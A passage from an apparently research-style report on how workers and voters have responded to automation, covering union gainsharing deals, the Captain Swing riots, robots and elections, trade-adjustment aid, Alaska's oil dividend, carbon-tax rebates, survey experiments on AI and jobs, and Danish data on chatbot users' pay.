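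Much of the harm fell on people who had no vote. West Coast longshoremen with less seniority called the 1960 deal an "old man's contract" because it paid for retirements they were decades away from. When callers began dialling long-distance numbers themselves, the Bell telephone companies avoided nearly all layoffs of regular operators by halting permanent hiring up to a year ahead and taking on temporary staff, whose jobs ended with the changeover. A port or railway that sheds jobs by attrition never hires the young people who would have taken them. Those people have no grievance to file and may not know what they have lost, which helps explain why attrition causes so little open conflict.

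These cases may prove little, because writers chose them after the fact from strong unions in a growing economy. The timing gives some support to the concern about the economy. National unemployment fell from 5.7 percent in 1963 to 3.5 percent in 1969, then rose to 5.9 percent in 1971. The dock strike began in July 1971 and the Kaiser strike in February 1972. But Kaiser's bonus had already fallen to its 1965 low while unemployment was falling, so a weak economy cannot fully explain the plans' problems. Nobody knows how many similar bargains failed unrecorded, so these cases cannot show how often such deals work.

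Comparisons within a single case are less affected by this problem. At Kaiser, the same workers largely tolerated new machinery but fought over the bonus during the same years. On the West Coast, the same union gave up a job guarantee while work was plentiful and later struck to recover one after work became scarce.

The strength of the unions is a bigger obstacle to applying these cases elsewhere. The employers' promises were believable because the unions could strike. Kaiser improved its formula in 1972 because 6,500 workers had struck for 43 days, and the longshoremen also won a new guarantee by striking. Workers without a union could receive the same offer, but if the employer later changed the terms, they could do little except quit unless the promise was in a law or a contract that a court would enforce.

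## Elections and unrest after automation, and what compensation payments changed

People who have no union or contract can still respond to automation by protesting or voting. Economists have tried to measure this response by comparing places that adopted many machines with places that adopted few. These comparisons can mislead because places do not adopt machines at random. A farmer who fears a riot may put off buying a machine, and a region that buys many robots may be losing factories for other reasons. The usual remedy is an instrumental variable, a feature of a place that makes machines more likely there but should not otherwise affect people's behaviour. If unrest also varies with that feature, the machines are the probable cause.

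### Riots and strikes

English farm labourers once earned up to half of their winter income from threshing, which separates grain from husks. Horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive. In the Captain Swing riots, which began in August 1830, labourers set fires, attacked officials and broke machines in more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

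Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, traced threshing machines through newspaper advertisements and farm surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes in England and Wales. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no known machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with at least one. They used heavy clay soil as an instrument for the number of machines, because wheat was the only crop worth threshing with the early machines and British farmers grew less of it on heavy clay. All-clay parishes had about half as many machines as parishes without clay. Clay had no link with unrest before 1830, or with poor relief or population density. In 1830–32, an all-clay parish had about 0.2 fewer riots than one without clay, a large gap given the average of 0.3 riots per parish.

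The effect of a single machine is less certain. In the simple comparison, each recorded machine is associated with about 0.4 extra riots, but the soil method gives more than six. Caprettini and Voth attribute much of the gap to missing records. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had a published advertisement mentioning one. If the records included roughly one machine in nine everywhere, six riots per recorded machine would be about 0.7 per actual machine, a more plausible figure.

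Labourers who could find other work rioted less. In the half of parishes nearer to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had already enclosed the common land on which labourers kept animals. Both results come from simple comparisons that don't use the soil method, but they fit the break-even rule for accepting a machine, since a worker who can find another job loses less from it.

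England's parishes also funded poor relief, but it did not prevent the riots. The surviving data are too thin to show whether more generous relief would have. Voth told the American Economic Association that welfare systems matter more as technology destroys more jobs. He may be right, but his evidence is about alternative jobs, not payments.

The riots may have delayed the technology. A 2017 version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that patenting and the adoption of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted. The abstract of the published article leaves this out, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence linking machines to riots.

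New technology can also cause unrest among workers who benefit from it. Molinder, Karlsson and Enflo (2021), in *More Power to the People*, studied strikes in early twentieth-century Sweden as electricity spread. They used the fact that the grid grew outward from hydroelectric plants, so a parish's distance from a plant affected when it got power, whatever its earlier labour relations. According to a VoxEU summary, their data cover 2,487 parishes and separate offensive strikes, such as those for higher wages, from defensive strikes against wage cuts or worse conditions. Strikes increased after electricity arrived, but they were mostly offensive and most common in industries that were hiring.

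Swedish strikers were apparently using a stronger bargaining position to claim part of the gains. Strike counts alone would have made this look like resistance to electricity. Sharing the gains earlier might have prevented some of these strikes, but workers in demand could also have accepted their share and asked for more.

### Robots and votes

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, tested whether industrial robots affected the 2016 American presidential election. They estimated each area's exposure from its residents' industries and the number of robots each industry added nationally between 2011 and 2015. Then they compared 3,108 counties by how much the Republican share of the two-party vote rose between 2012 and 2016. The table shows how much more that share rose in a county at the 75th percentile of exposure than in one at the 25th.

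| Method | Extra rise in Republican share |
|---|---|
| Simple comparison | 1.3 points |
| Comparing counties within the same state, with controls for jobs, population and Chinese imports | 0.4 points |
| The same, using each area's 1980 mix of industries as the instrument | 0.9 points |

Using the 1980 mix removes the effect of later changes in a county's industries. But the instrument still includes the American pace of robot adoption, so other trouble in robot-heavy industries such as car making could be mistaken for an effect of robots. Frey and colleagues therefore also tried the pace of adoption in ten European countries. With all the controls included, this instrument predicted American robot use so poorly that the result was too imprecise to be useful.

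They also calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won if robot exposure had grown by 95 percent less. That result depends on Pennsylvania, which she wins in their calculation by 0.01 percent of the vote. If the 0.4-point estimate is right instead of the 0.9-point one, she gains only Michigan and Donald Trump still wins the election. Robots probably added to his vote, but the evidence that they decided the election is much weaker.

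In Europe, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied individuals instead of counties. Measuring exposure by current job would miss a welder who lost a job to a robot and now works in a shop. They therefore estimated exposure from the kinds of jobs that people with similar characteristics held in the region before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was adopting robots. To isolate the effect of robots, they used the pace of adoption in other countries.

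Between the late 1990s and 2016, support for radical-right parties averaged about 5 percent and was 3.5 percentage points higher at the 75th percentile of exposure to automation than at the 25th, according to Bocconi University. The World's *The Italian job* (2022) gives a smaller gap of 2.8 points on a base of 4.8 percent. Either would be a large effect, and it remains after controls for hostility to immigration, traditional values and fear of losing status.

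These votes were not a demand to stop automation. Chaudoin and Mangini (2021) counted Trump's tweets up to April 2020 and found 29 that mentioned automation, robots or technology, compared with at least 528 that mentioned trade or tariffs. Politicians may gain from the anger that automation causes while proposing action on imports or immigrants instead.

Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *Robotization and the Political Response of Politicians*, found that Trump made about 0.8 more visits in October 2016 to areas one standard deviation higher in robot exposure, roughly doubling the average number of visits, but found no such pattern for Clinton. The estimate for Trump's whole campaign was too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and without data on earlier elections they could not rule out that any Republican would have visited the same industrial swing states. In areas with a lot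 of manufacturing, members of Congress also voted slightly more conservatively where robot exposure was higher. Voters who blame foreigners for lost jobs can still produce tariffs and unstable governments, even if these results might reassure an AI company worried about regulation.

### Workers who gained from digital technology

If losing out moves people towards radical parties, gaining might make them more content with the government. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll tested this in *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar*, using British surveys that questioned the same people repeatedly between 1997 and 2017. They measured digitalization as the value of computers, software and communications equipment per worker in each industry. They compared each person's answers over time while that person stayed in one industry, so fixed traits such as personality and family background could not explain the results.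 They also checked the results using US investment in the same industry, which British politics was unlikely to influence.

For each extra £1,000 of digital equipment per worker, graduates' take-home pay rose by about £768 a year, while workers with no qualifications lost about £312. Graduates also became about 0.6 percentage points more likely to support the Conservative Party, 0.6 points more likely to vote, and more likely to support whichever party was in government. Larger gains over many years might influence more people politically.

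The Conservatives benefited from this only after they took office in 2010. Before then, digitalization did not clearly increase support for them or for the Labour government. Gallego and colleagues think that people who are doing well reward the government, and that people who earn more prefer parties that favour lower taxes. Both motives helped the Conservatives once they were in government.

Workers did not need to know that computers were behind their raises to become more politically content. Ordinary wages are therefore a useful way to spread contentment, but a poor way to win support for a particular technology or company. The surveys also show that some workers with little education moved towards the UK Independence Party, a right-wing populist party, as their industries digitalized, although the data on this start only in 2013.

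In 2015, about 61 percent of the sample had the upper-secondary or higher qualifications associated with wage gains, and about 20 percent were clear losers. Winners outnumbered losers because the technology mostly helped educated people. If AI replaced graduates' work instead, the same mechanism could turn graduates, who usually vote, against the government.

### Trade as a stand-in for technology

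Much of the evidence on whether compensation changes votes comes from trade, because the United States has a special program for people who lose jobs to imports but none for people who lose them to machines. Trade is a good comparison in some ways. Trade and automation both raise national income while concentrating losses on particular towns and occupations, and the Bocconi researchers found that people who lose from either tend to vote in similar ways.

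Voters can blame somebody for imports more easily than for automation. Margalit (2011) found in *Costly Jobs* that American voters punished the president's party substantially more for local jobs lost to foreign competition, especially offshoring, than for jobs lost to other causes. Governments can also put tariffs on imports, but few politicians have offered a comparable remedy for automation. Payments that calm anger about job losses from trade may therefore have a smaller effect when the cause is automation, because there may be less anger to calm.

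Colantone, one of the Bocconi researchers, says that losses from automation are easier to compensate than losses from trade. Import competition can close an entire industrial district, but firms that buy robots are usually growing and make profits that a government can tax. AI may resemble trade more than earlier machines did in that voters can easily name the few companies that sell it.

### Aid to people harmed by trade

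The American program, Trade Adjustment Assistance, pays for training and extends income support for workers whose jobs the Department of Labor certifies as lost to trade. Margalit matched eight years of applications with votes in more than 3,000 counties. Between the 2000 and 2004 elections, trade-related job losses cost the president fewer votes where the department had certified more of the harmed workers. Good Authority, a site run by political scientists, described the overall effect of trade-related losses as modest but politically relevant, which limits how many votes aid could win back.

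Ritchie and You (2021) similarly found in *Trump and trade* that, in the 2016 primaries and general election, places that received more aid gave less support to Trump, who was campaigning against globalization. *The Politics of Trade Adjustment Versus Trade Protection* examined demands for protection instead of votes. Among counties equally exposed to imports, those with a history of successful aid petitions produced fewer calls for trade protection, and the same was true within the steel industry. If compensating displaced workers also reduced demands to restrict AI, that could matter more to developers than a few points in an election.

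These findings do not prove that the aid changed minds. Workers get it only if someone files a petition, so places with active unions or competent state officials may receive more of it and also vote differently for other reasons. Surveys that followed individual Americans through the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections also suggest that exposure to trade-related layoffs made people more protectionist but barely changed how they voted. The county results could reflect something other than laid-off workers changing sides, such as local economies recovering faster when people can retrain.

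A larger and quicker payment had only a limited effect on votes. In summer 2018, after other countries retaliated against Trump's tariffs, his administration announced $12 billion in subsidies for farmers. Blanchard, Bown and Chor (2024) found that Republican candidates for Congress lost support that November in counties exposed to the retaliation, and that the subsidies only partly offset the loss. Farmers had reason to see the money as compensation for damage the same government had caused. Workers may take a similar view of severance pay from an employer that automates their jobs.

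Even a program that helps workers needs continued political support. The Labor Department's authority to certify new groups of workers for Trade Adjustment Assistance lapsed in July 2022 because Congress did not renew it. People who have already received aid after a layoff have little reason to campaign for the next group, so the commitment problem also arises between voters and their government.

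### European welfare states and workers who kept their jobs

Studies of automation itself are less encouraging. Gingrich (2019), in *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?*, pooled 20 rounds of an international survey and compared countries' early-retirement benefits, public services and labour-market rules. Workers exposed to technological change were more likely to vote for the mainstream left and for right-wing populists, and differences in compensation mattered little. Where spending and regulation did make a difference, they were associated with more populist voting among these workers. Generous spending may not have caused this, since governments often spend more where industrial decline is worse.

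In *Does automation increase support for the far right?*, Jacobs, Tasin and Mannan (2024) review this research and take a more hopeful view. They cite Halikiopoulou and Vlandas, who found that unemployment increased far-right support in European countries with low unemployment benefits and weak job protection, but not in those with high benefits and strong protection. They also quote Gingrich's view that social programs probably prevented much radicalization after economic shocks. The two conclusions are compatible if benefits help people who become unemployed but do little for people who fear automation while still at work.

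Workers who stay in routine jobs may outnumber those who lose them. In a British study that Jacobs and colleagues cite, only 3.4 percent of routine workers ended up unemployed, and most stayed in routine jobs. In Germany, Switzerland and Britain, Kurer found that workers who remained in routine jobs turned to the populist right, while those who had left or lost such jobs tended to support the left or stop voting. Unemployment benefits and severance pay would therefore not reach most of the people driving the backlash.

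Gainsharing reaches workers who keep their jobs, but a bonus may not help much if they are voting out of fear that their occupation is losing its place in society. Jacobs and colleagues cite Van Overbeke, who reported less voting against the government where institutions had negotiated automation to spread its benefits more fairly. Such negotiation gives workers a say as well as money, so the result does not show the effect of payment alone.

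### Alaska's oil dividend

Alaska has the best-known example of sharing an industry's proceeds with the public. A 1976 amendment to the state constitution requires at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests them. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend from the fund's earnings. The first dividend was $1,000, and the 2024 payment was $1,702.

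Jay Hammond, the governor who championed the dividend, wanted residents to have a personal reason to stop politicians from spending the fund. This worked for a long time. In 1999 the state, short of money after a fall in oil prices, asked voters whether it could use part of the fund's earnings to balance the budget after paying dividends. About 83 percent said no, although the alternative was spending cuts or new taxes in a state without an income tax.

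The protection weakened when oil revenue fell again. Voters had defended the fund's savings for decades, but the dividend proved easier to cut. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for it, and a 2018 law let the state draw on the fund's earnings every year to pay for government. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that year after promising full dividends, yet most later payments have been well below what the original formula would give. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, the same amount as the first one but worth less than a third as much after inflation.

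It is much less clear that the dividend made Alaskans support oil drilling. Oil also pays for their schools and roads and employs many of them, so they would probably favour the industry even without the dividend. Because the dividend comes from a large investment fund, a new oilfield hardly changes next year's payment. Similarly, a fund that invested in AI companies would give people a stake in those companies' profits but little reason to approve of a particular use of AI.

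Equal payments are also poor compensation for a lost job. A dividend of $1,702 a year for twenty years is worth about $21,000 today at a discount rate of 5 percent, a quarter of the $84,000 that a worker on $60,000 typically loses after a mass layoff when the economy is strong. A similar worker who keeps their job receives the same dividend, so the displaced worker is still $84,000 worse off by comparison.

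### Carbon-tax rebates

Canada and Switzerland have tried to make unpopular carbon charges acceptable by returning the proceeds. Canada's federal government introduced a consumer carbon charge in 2019 in provinces without an adequate scheme, and returned about 90 percent of the money to households. Most got back more than they paid in the charge itself, because richer households use more fuel. Switzerland has taxed heating fuels since 2008 and returns much of the revenue as an equal credit on each resident's compulsory health insurance.

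Mildenberger, Lachapelle and colleagues (2022), in *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing*, surveyed residents of Canada and Switzerland. In Canada they surveyed the same people five times before, during and after the start of the policy. Many people in both countries did not know about the rebate, and those who did tended to underestimate it. When the researchers told a random group how much their households received, support rose modestly in Switzerland. In Canada it did not rise and may have fallen, especially among Conservative voters. Party loyalty affected people's opinions of the rebate more than its value did.

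These surveys tested the Canadian rebate in its least visible form, as a credit on the annual tax return. From July 2022 the government paid it every three months. An Ontario family of four received $1,120 in 2024–25, or $280 a quarter. The charge added 17.6 cents to each litre of petrol that year, so a family that bought 50 litres a week paid $8.80 a week, or about $460 over the year. Many such families received more than they paid, even counting the charge on heating, but they paid the charge every week and received the rebate only four times a year. Some banks labelled the deposit so vaguely that the government moved in 2024 to require a clearer name.

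The more frequent payments did not save the policy. The Conservative opposition campaigned to abolish the charge during a period of high inflation, and some Liberals also turned against it. Mark Carney, the new Liberal prime minister, ended the consumer charge effective April 1, 2025, and most households received a final payment that month. In June 2021, 51.6 percent of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have allowed a higher levy, though the existing levy continued.

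The comparison with a carbon charge is imperfect, because a carbon charge is meant to raise the price of something people buy, whereas automation should eventually lower prices. But an AI dividend could face a similar difficulty. Layoffs would be sudden and easy to blame on the technology, while the payment would look like any other government deposit.

### Who gets the credit

Voters sometimes reward a policy that has not raised their incomes. Autor, Beck and colleagues (2026) found in *Help for the Heartland?* that by 2023, Trump's 2018–19 tariffs had not raised employment or earnings in the regions they protected. Yet a 2024 version of the study reported that people in those regions became more likely to vote for him in 2020. Blanchard and colleagues had found no such gain for Republicans in the 2018 elections, so the credit may have taken time to build or may have gone to Trump personally.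 Unlike the Canadian rebate, the tariffs had a famous sponsor who repeatedly told voters whom the policy was meant to help.

An employer's bonus has some of the same advantages. It appears on a payslip, comes from a known source and can arrive monthly, so workers are unlikely to overlook it as many Canadians overlooked their rebate. They will also notice when it shrinks, as Kaiser Steel found. But workers may credit only their employer, since sharing in the savings from a machine gives them no particular reason to vote for the politicians who allowed the machine, or to trust other companies that use the same technology.

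## Survey experiments on what voters want when machines threaten jobs

Election results are a crude guide to what people want done about automation, because few ballots offer a choice between paying displaced workers and slowing automation. Researchers can ask people about that choice directly in a survey experiment. They show randomly assigned groups different information, such as a news story about layoffs, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the groups are random, a difference in answers too large to be luck must come from the information.

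Survey experiments identify causes more reliably than comparisons between regions, but they measure stated opinions rather than votes. Someone who favours a robot tax in a survey does not have to pay higher prices for it, and reading about layoffs at a factory is very different from losing a job. Researchers can learn which way a piece of information moves opinion, but not whether anyone would act on the new opinion. To learn how long the change lasts, they have to survey the same people again.

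### Promoting AI, restraining it or compensating people

The largest of these experiments, *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), tested all three policies in a survey of 11,418 adults in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to report results selectively. Three random groups each read a different statement by an invented politician, and a fourth read none. In the optimistic statement, the politician predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised to promote AI and automation. In the pessimistic one, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced one, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both.

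Among people who read no statement, 66 percent thought AI would reduce the number of jobs and 64 percent wanted politicians to intervene. Battiston and colleagues offered a choice of three Change.org petitions, one matching each statement, and 45 percent were willing to sign one. The table shows how each statement changed the answers, in percentage points.

| Answer | Optimistic | Balanced | Pessimistic |
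|---|---|---|---|
| Politicians should intervene | −2.6 | +4.0 | +6.7 |
| Mentions job losses when giving reasons | −2.9 | +5.5 | +12.1 |
| Willing to sign a petition | −3.0 | −3.5 | No clear change |

The pessimistic statement made people want more intervention but had much less effect on which kind they wanted. Participants could choose any number of nine policies. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulating technology firms, for education, and for redistribution such as a universal income or higher unemployment benefits. The increases were about the same size, so people apparently favoured more policies of every sort once a politician had raised the subject. The threat of job losses created no particular demand for compensation. Robot taxes were an exception, with clearly higher support after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic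 one.

Battiston and colleagues conclude that making AI a political issue reduces people's willingness to mobilize. The optimistic and balanced statements had this effect, but the pessimistic statement had no clear effect on signing, so the results do not suggest that a politician would lose support by campaigning against AI.

The petitions also show that stated preferences can be far from behaviour. About 43 percent of the whole sample said they intended to sign, but only around 3 percent did so when they reached the link at the end of the survey. Of those who signed, 52 percent chose the balanced petition, whose promise to promote the technology while protecting workers is close to the bargain behind gainsharing. Another 36 percent chose the pessimistic petition and 12 percent the optimistic one. But only about 340 people signed any of them, and they may not be typical of voters.

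About two months later, 2,991 participants answered again, and the groups no longer differed in the policies they wanted. A single speech evidently has little lasting effect, though a long campaign or a wave of actual layoffs could have much more.

### News about one's own job

*The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2022) got a stronger response by telling people about the automation risk in occupations like their own. The researchers asked 4,284 American workers and job seekers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation within ten years. The average answer was about 35 percent. They then told a random half the average risk that people in similar occupations had reported in an earlier survey. This was bad news for anyone who had guessed lower and good news for anyone who had guessed higher.

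People who learned that their job's risk of automation was at least 50 points above their own guess wanted an average income tax rate 4 points higher and a much larger universal basic income. They also rated themselves 9 points more likely to join a union, which could give them a say in how their employer uses machines. They were no more likely to say they would retrain or change occupation. People who learned that the risk was lower than they had guessed barely changed how much redistribution they wanted.

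The 4-point effect is small compared with the differences that already existed. Among people who received no news, those with no fear of automation wanted an average income tax rate below 15 percent, while those certain of losing their job wanted about a third. Most of that gap probably has other causes, such as income or general outlook, although the effect may also be small because seeing a number on a screen only partly changes people's beliefs.

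Battiston and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Anelli and others showed workers videos of a language model performing their occupation's most frequent core task. The videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution.

Using AI oneself had nearly the opposite effect in Britain. For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia gave 1,041 people with ChatGPT accounts three short office tasks in July 2023, including improving an email and answering questions about a difficult text. They encouraged about half to use ChatGPT and told the rest not to. The users became no more worried about losing their jobs, and were 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want government limits on it. Yet they supported government training programmes more and placed themselves further to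 the left. Haslberger and colleagues think the users expected to do well themselves but worried about others.

That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for wider support for compensation is weak. Using ChatGPT raised men's support for unemployment benefits by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale and lowered women's by the same amount. The average effect looked positive because the sample had too many men. The ChatGPT of 2023 was also a tool that users controlled, whereas the videos showed a machine doing the worker's job. People may welcome AI as a tool and still want limits once it can do the job without them.

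### Why the experiments disagree

Other experiments found that the threat of automation did not increase support for transfers or limits. In *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, Ladreit (2022) had 2,977 Americans read about a food manufacturer laying off 20 percent of its staff. Some read that machines would replace the workers, and others were given no reason. Reading about automation did not increase support for government intervention. It made people more likely to think the company was justified, and more anxious about American jobs in general but not about their own.

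Close to 75 percent of the people who were given no reason for the layoffs already supported retraining and financial help for those laid off. Ladreit's experiment therefore suggests that people want to help laid-off workers whatever the cause, so naming automation as the cause does not increase support. Golin and Rauh's finding can also be right, because they measured the effect of the threat itself by comparing people who received news about their own risk with people who received none.

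Survey results also depend on which policies respondents are asked about. Haslberger and colleagues describe a Spanish experiment by Aina Gallego and others in which information about technological risks increased support for slowing technological change but not for compensation. Ladreit reports that Wu, who used news stories like Ladreit's, similarly found more demand to restrict companies' use of new technology. Golin and Rauh did not ask about slowing or restricting technology, so they could not have found that demand.

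Researchers also classify the same policy differently. Golin and Rauh count a tax on robot income as redistribution, whereas Battiston and colleagues describe an automation tax as a restriction on technology. Ladreit treats higher taxes on firms as punishment. A robot tax could both slow automation and pay for compensation, so a respondent who supports one may want either effect.

Non-experimental surveys also point to demand for transfers. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which reviews this research, reports that workers at risk from automation tend to support compensation but not necessarily social investment, such as education and training. They also care about the pace and terms of change. However, Haslberger and colleagues report that Zhang's experiments changed Americans' beliefs about automation but not the policies they wanted. Overall, the evidence suggests that a threat to one's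 own job modestly raises demand for transfers, at least when people aren't offered the option of slowing the technology. When they are, some prefer that option.

### Fairness, prices and reassurance

Companies might hope to avoid a backlash by explaining the benefits of automation. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues tested this in March 2022 on 8,033 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States (*Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*, 2024). Participants read about a firm introducing labour-saving technology, then rated the fairness of its decision on a five-point scale. The average rating was 3.23 among people who read only about lost jobs and wages, and 3.68 among those who read that some jobs would go, others would appear and prices might fall. It was only 3.37 among those who saw specific figures for the gains and losses, perhaps because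 the vaguer wording let people imagine larger benefits.

Lower prices improved the ratings most. Among respondents given specific figures, which varied at random, the average rating was 3.52 when the product's price halved and 3.19 when it did not change. Pay cuts lowered the ratings, but raises did not improve them. However, only high-skilled staff got raises, and the low-skilled workers who kept their jobs always took a pay cut, so Magistro and colleagues did not test whether the public would think automation fairer if the remaining factory workers shared in the savings.

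None of this information changed which policies people supported. Retraining was the most popular response in every group. A firm that passes its savings on to customers may look fairer to them without reducing demands for government action.

*The End of Work is Near, Isn't It?* (Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg, 2022) surveyed 5,147 people in Germany and the United States in early 2019. More than half expected automation to raise unemployment, but fewer than 30 percent worried about their own jobs. A randomly chosen group then read about research showing that industrial robots had not significantly reduced total employment. Their fear of higher unemployment fell by about 0.15 standard deviations, mainly among people who had been pessimistic.

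The reassuring fact made pessimists less afraid of automation, but they wanted as much government intervention as before. Optimists wanted less, while people who had been neutral wanted somewhat more. Arntz and colleagues found no sign in a follow-up that the change in beliefs had faded.

### Whether money can replace a job

Every plan to compensate displaced workers assumes that money can make up for a lost job. That may be false for people who value work for reasons other than pay. In June and July 2026, *What is Work For?* (Jacobs 2026) surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, of whom 7,106 were working. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the survey. The survey can show which attitudes are correlated, but it was not an experiment, so it can't show whether one causes another.

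Jacobs starts from a simple model in which the payment that would persuade someone to leave a job equals the salary plus the money value of the job's other benefits, minus the value of what the person could find outside it. Suppose a job pays $60,000 a year. A worker who values its purpose and companionship at $10,000 a year more than anything life outside would offer would need $70,000 to leave. A worker who values free time at $12,000 a year more than the job's other benefits would accept $48,000.

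Jacobs asked workers whether they would quit for a guaranteed income of 60 percent of their salary with benefits preserved, then raised the offer in steps to 120 percent. A slight majority would quit for 80 percent of their salary, and about 75 percent would quit for their full salary, but 20 percent would not quit even for 120 percent. The table divides workers by what they said mattered most to them about work.

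| What matters most | Share of workers classified | Offer at which half would quit | Refused even 120 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, learning or helping society | 33% | 90% of salary | 23% |
| Pay and benefits | 26% | 80% | 14% |
| Colleagues and community | 23% | 80% | 17% |
| Status and recognition | 17% | 70% | 17% |

After adjusting for income, occupation and other differences, Jacobs estimates that people who work mainly for purpose want only slightly more to leave their jobs than people who work mainly for money. The difference is between about 2 and 6 percent of salary, or roughly $1,100 to $3,500 a year on a $60,000 salary. Half of each group would quit for less than their full salary, so the typical worker seems to value free time more than the non-monetary side of the job.

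Workers motivated by status required the least compensation, perhaps because many of them did not plan to stop working. When Jacobs asked what people would do if they lost their job and received a basic income, 55 percent of this group said they would look for other paid work or start a business. Among those who worked mainly for pay, 79 percent chose leisure.

The classification also overstates how many people work for something other than money. About a third of the classified workers gave their top rating to two or three kinds of reward, and Jacobs put each of them in whichever group was harder to qualify for. As a result, many people who rated pay and purpose equally highly count as working for purpose. The Indian participants, 29 percent of whom refused every offer, were also much more educated and urban than India's workforce.

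If respondents answered honestly, most people would accept money in place of a job, but only if the payments were close to full pay and certain to continue. Few gainsharing plans could provide that. Suppose an AI system that costs nothing to run replaces a worker earning $60,000, and the workers' whole share of the savings goes to that person, leaving nothing for the workers who stay. The usual Scanlon split would provide $45,000, or 75 percent of salary, a little below the offer that would satisfy half of all workers. An even split would provide 50 percent, less than the lowest offer in the survey, and Improshare's equipment rule would provide 10 percent.

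The offer was also voluntary. An employer that asks for volunteers will mostly attract people who value their jobs least, whereas compulsory layoffs can also hit the fifth who would refuse every amount on the list. Losing a job while friends and neighbours keep theirs may feel different from seeing a whole town stop work. Jacobs acknowledges that hypothetical answers may overstate attachment to work, because people give up no real money when they refuse an imaginary income. But people may also underestimate how much they would miss a job they complain about.

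Workers who thought AI was more likely to replace them would accept less money to leave their jobs. Fear may lead them to accept less by making the job look less secure, or pessimistic people may both expect replacement and settle for less. If fear is the cause, an employer could get consent for the least money from workers who feel they have no choice, and that consent might not last.

Jacobs also tested whether attachment to work explains why welfare payments have done so little to prevent votes for populist parties. People who worked mainly for pay were the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. But this pessimism rose more steeply with expected damage to jobs in their own industry among workers who valued purpose, colleagues or status. Part of that link may arise because both questions asked how good or bad AI's effects would be, and some people give similar answers to all such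 questions. The groups did not differ clearly in their intention to vote for a right-wing or populist party, or in how that intention related to fear of replacement. The survey gives little direct support to the idea that lost meaning drives the populist vote, though the idea remains plausible.

Apart from the individual bonus in the MIT survey, none of these experiments offered people money from the technology itself. A registered experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, comes closer by testing what people think about who owns the gains. Its plan is to tell a random group that AI may raise the returns to owning businesses, software and data centres, which belong mostly to wealthier households, just before asking about wealth inequality and taxes on capital. An experiment that described a specific dividend or bonus and then asked whether the automation should go ahead would test gainsharing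 more directly.

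## Who receives the gains from AI in 2025 and 2026: pay data and labour disputes

Chatbots have saved office workers some time, but almost none of that saving has reached their pay. Makers of memory chips have earned enormous profits from the demand for AI hardware, and some of their employees have won bonuses worth around half a million dollars. Hyundai's Korean workers struck this summer, partly to get a say over the company's planned use of humanoid robots. These cases involve real money and real employers, unlike the survey experiments, but only the car workers faced machines that could replace them.

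### Time saved and pay received

The best measurements of pay come from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. They chose 11 occupations that chatbots were likely to affect first, including software development, accounting, customer support and teaching. They matched the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared how the pay of chatbot users and non-users had changed since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

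Chatbot users' pay did not rise faster than that of similar non-users after ChatGPT's release, and Humlum and Vestergaard could rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent. They also found no effect among people who used chatbots daily or whose employers supplied the tool and trained them to use it. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9 percent more than similar non-users, and other users about 4 percent more, but both gaps were as large before ChatGPT existed. Software developers, who negotiate their own pay, did no better than teachers, whose pay is set centrally, though the estimates for single occupations are less precise.

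These results do not show what fraction of the gain reached pay (the pass-through), because the gain was small. In an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) put the average time saving at 3 percent. If workers had received 30 percent of that, their pay would have risen by 0.9 percent, too little for the newer estimates to detect. Workers' own answers are more informative. Almost 98 percent of users said chatbots had not changed their earnings, and the average reported earnings gain was between 0 and 0.5 percent, at most about a sixth of the time saved. Some users reported saving more than an hour a day. If they had received 30 percent of an hour saved in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, their pay would have risen by about 4 percent, but the records contain no sign of such a raise.

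Most users (85 percent) said they put saved time into other tasks, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks. Employers may therefore have received more work for the same pay. Workers may also overestimate how much time they save, as some experiments have found, or they may accept the same pay because the job has become easier.

In a competitive labour market, a worker who becomes more productive with a freely available tool should be able to get a raise, because another employer would pay for the extra output. Something like this may have happened to chatbot users who changed occupation, whose earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. However, they were not compared with people who changed occupation without using a chatbot, so much of the difference may come from moving to a better job. If workers do have to move to get a share of the gains, a gainsharing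 bonus would help those who stay.

The Danish records end in December 2024, before many companies used AI agents that carry out whole tasks. Evidence from other countries is mixed. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) found that earnings had risen in the occupations most exposed to AI, with little change in unemployment. But average earnings can rise without anyone getting a raise. A team of eight people earning $100,000 and two juniors earning $50,000 has an average pay of $90,000. If the juniors leave and the firm does not replace them, the average rises to $100,000.

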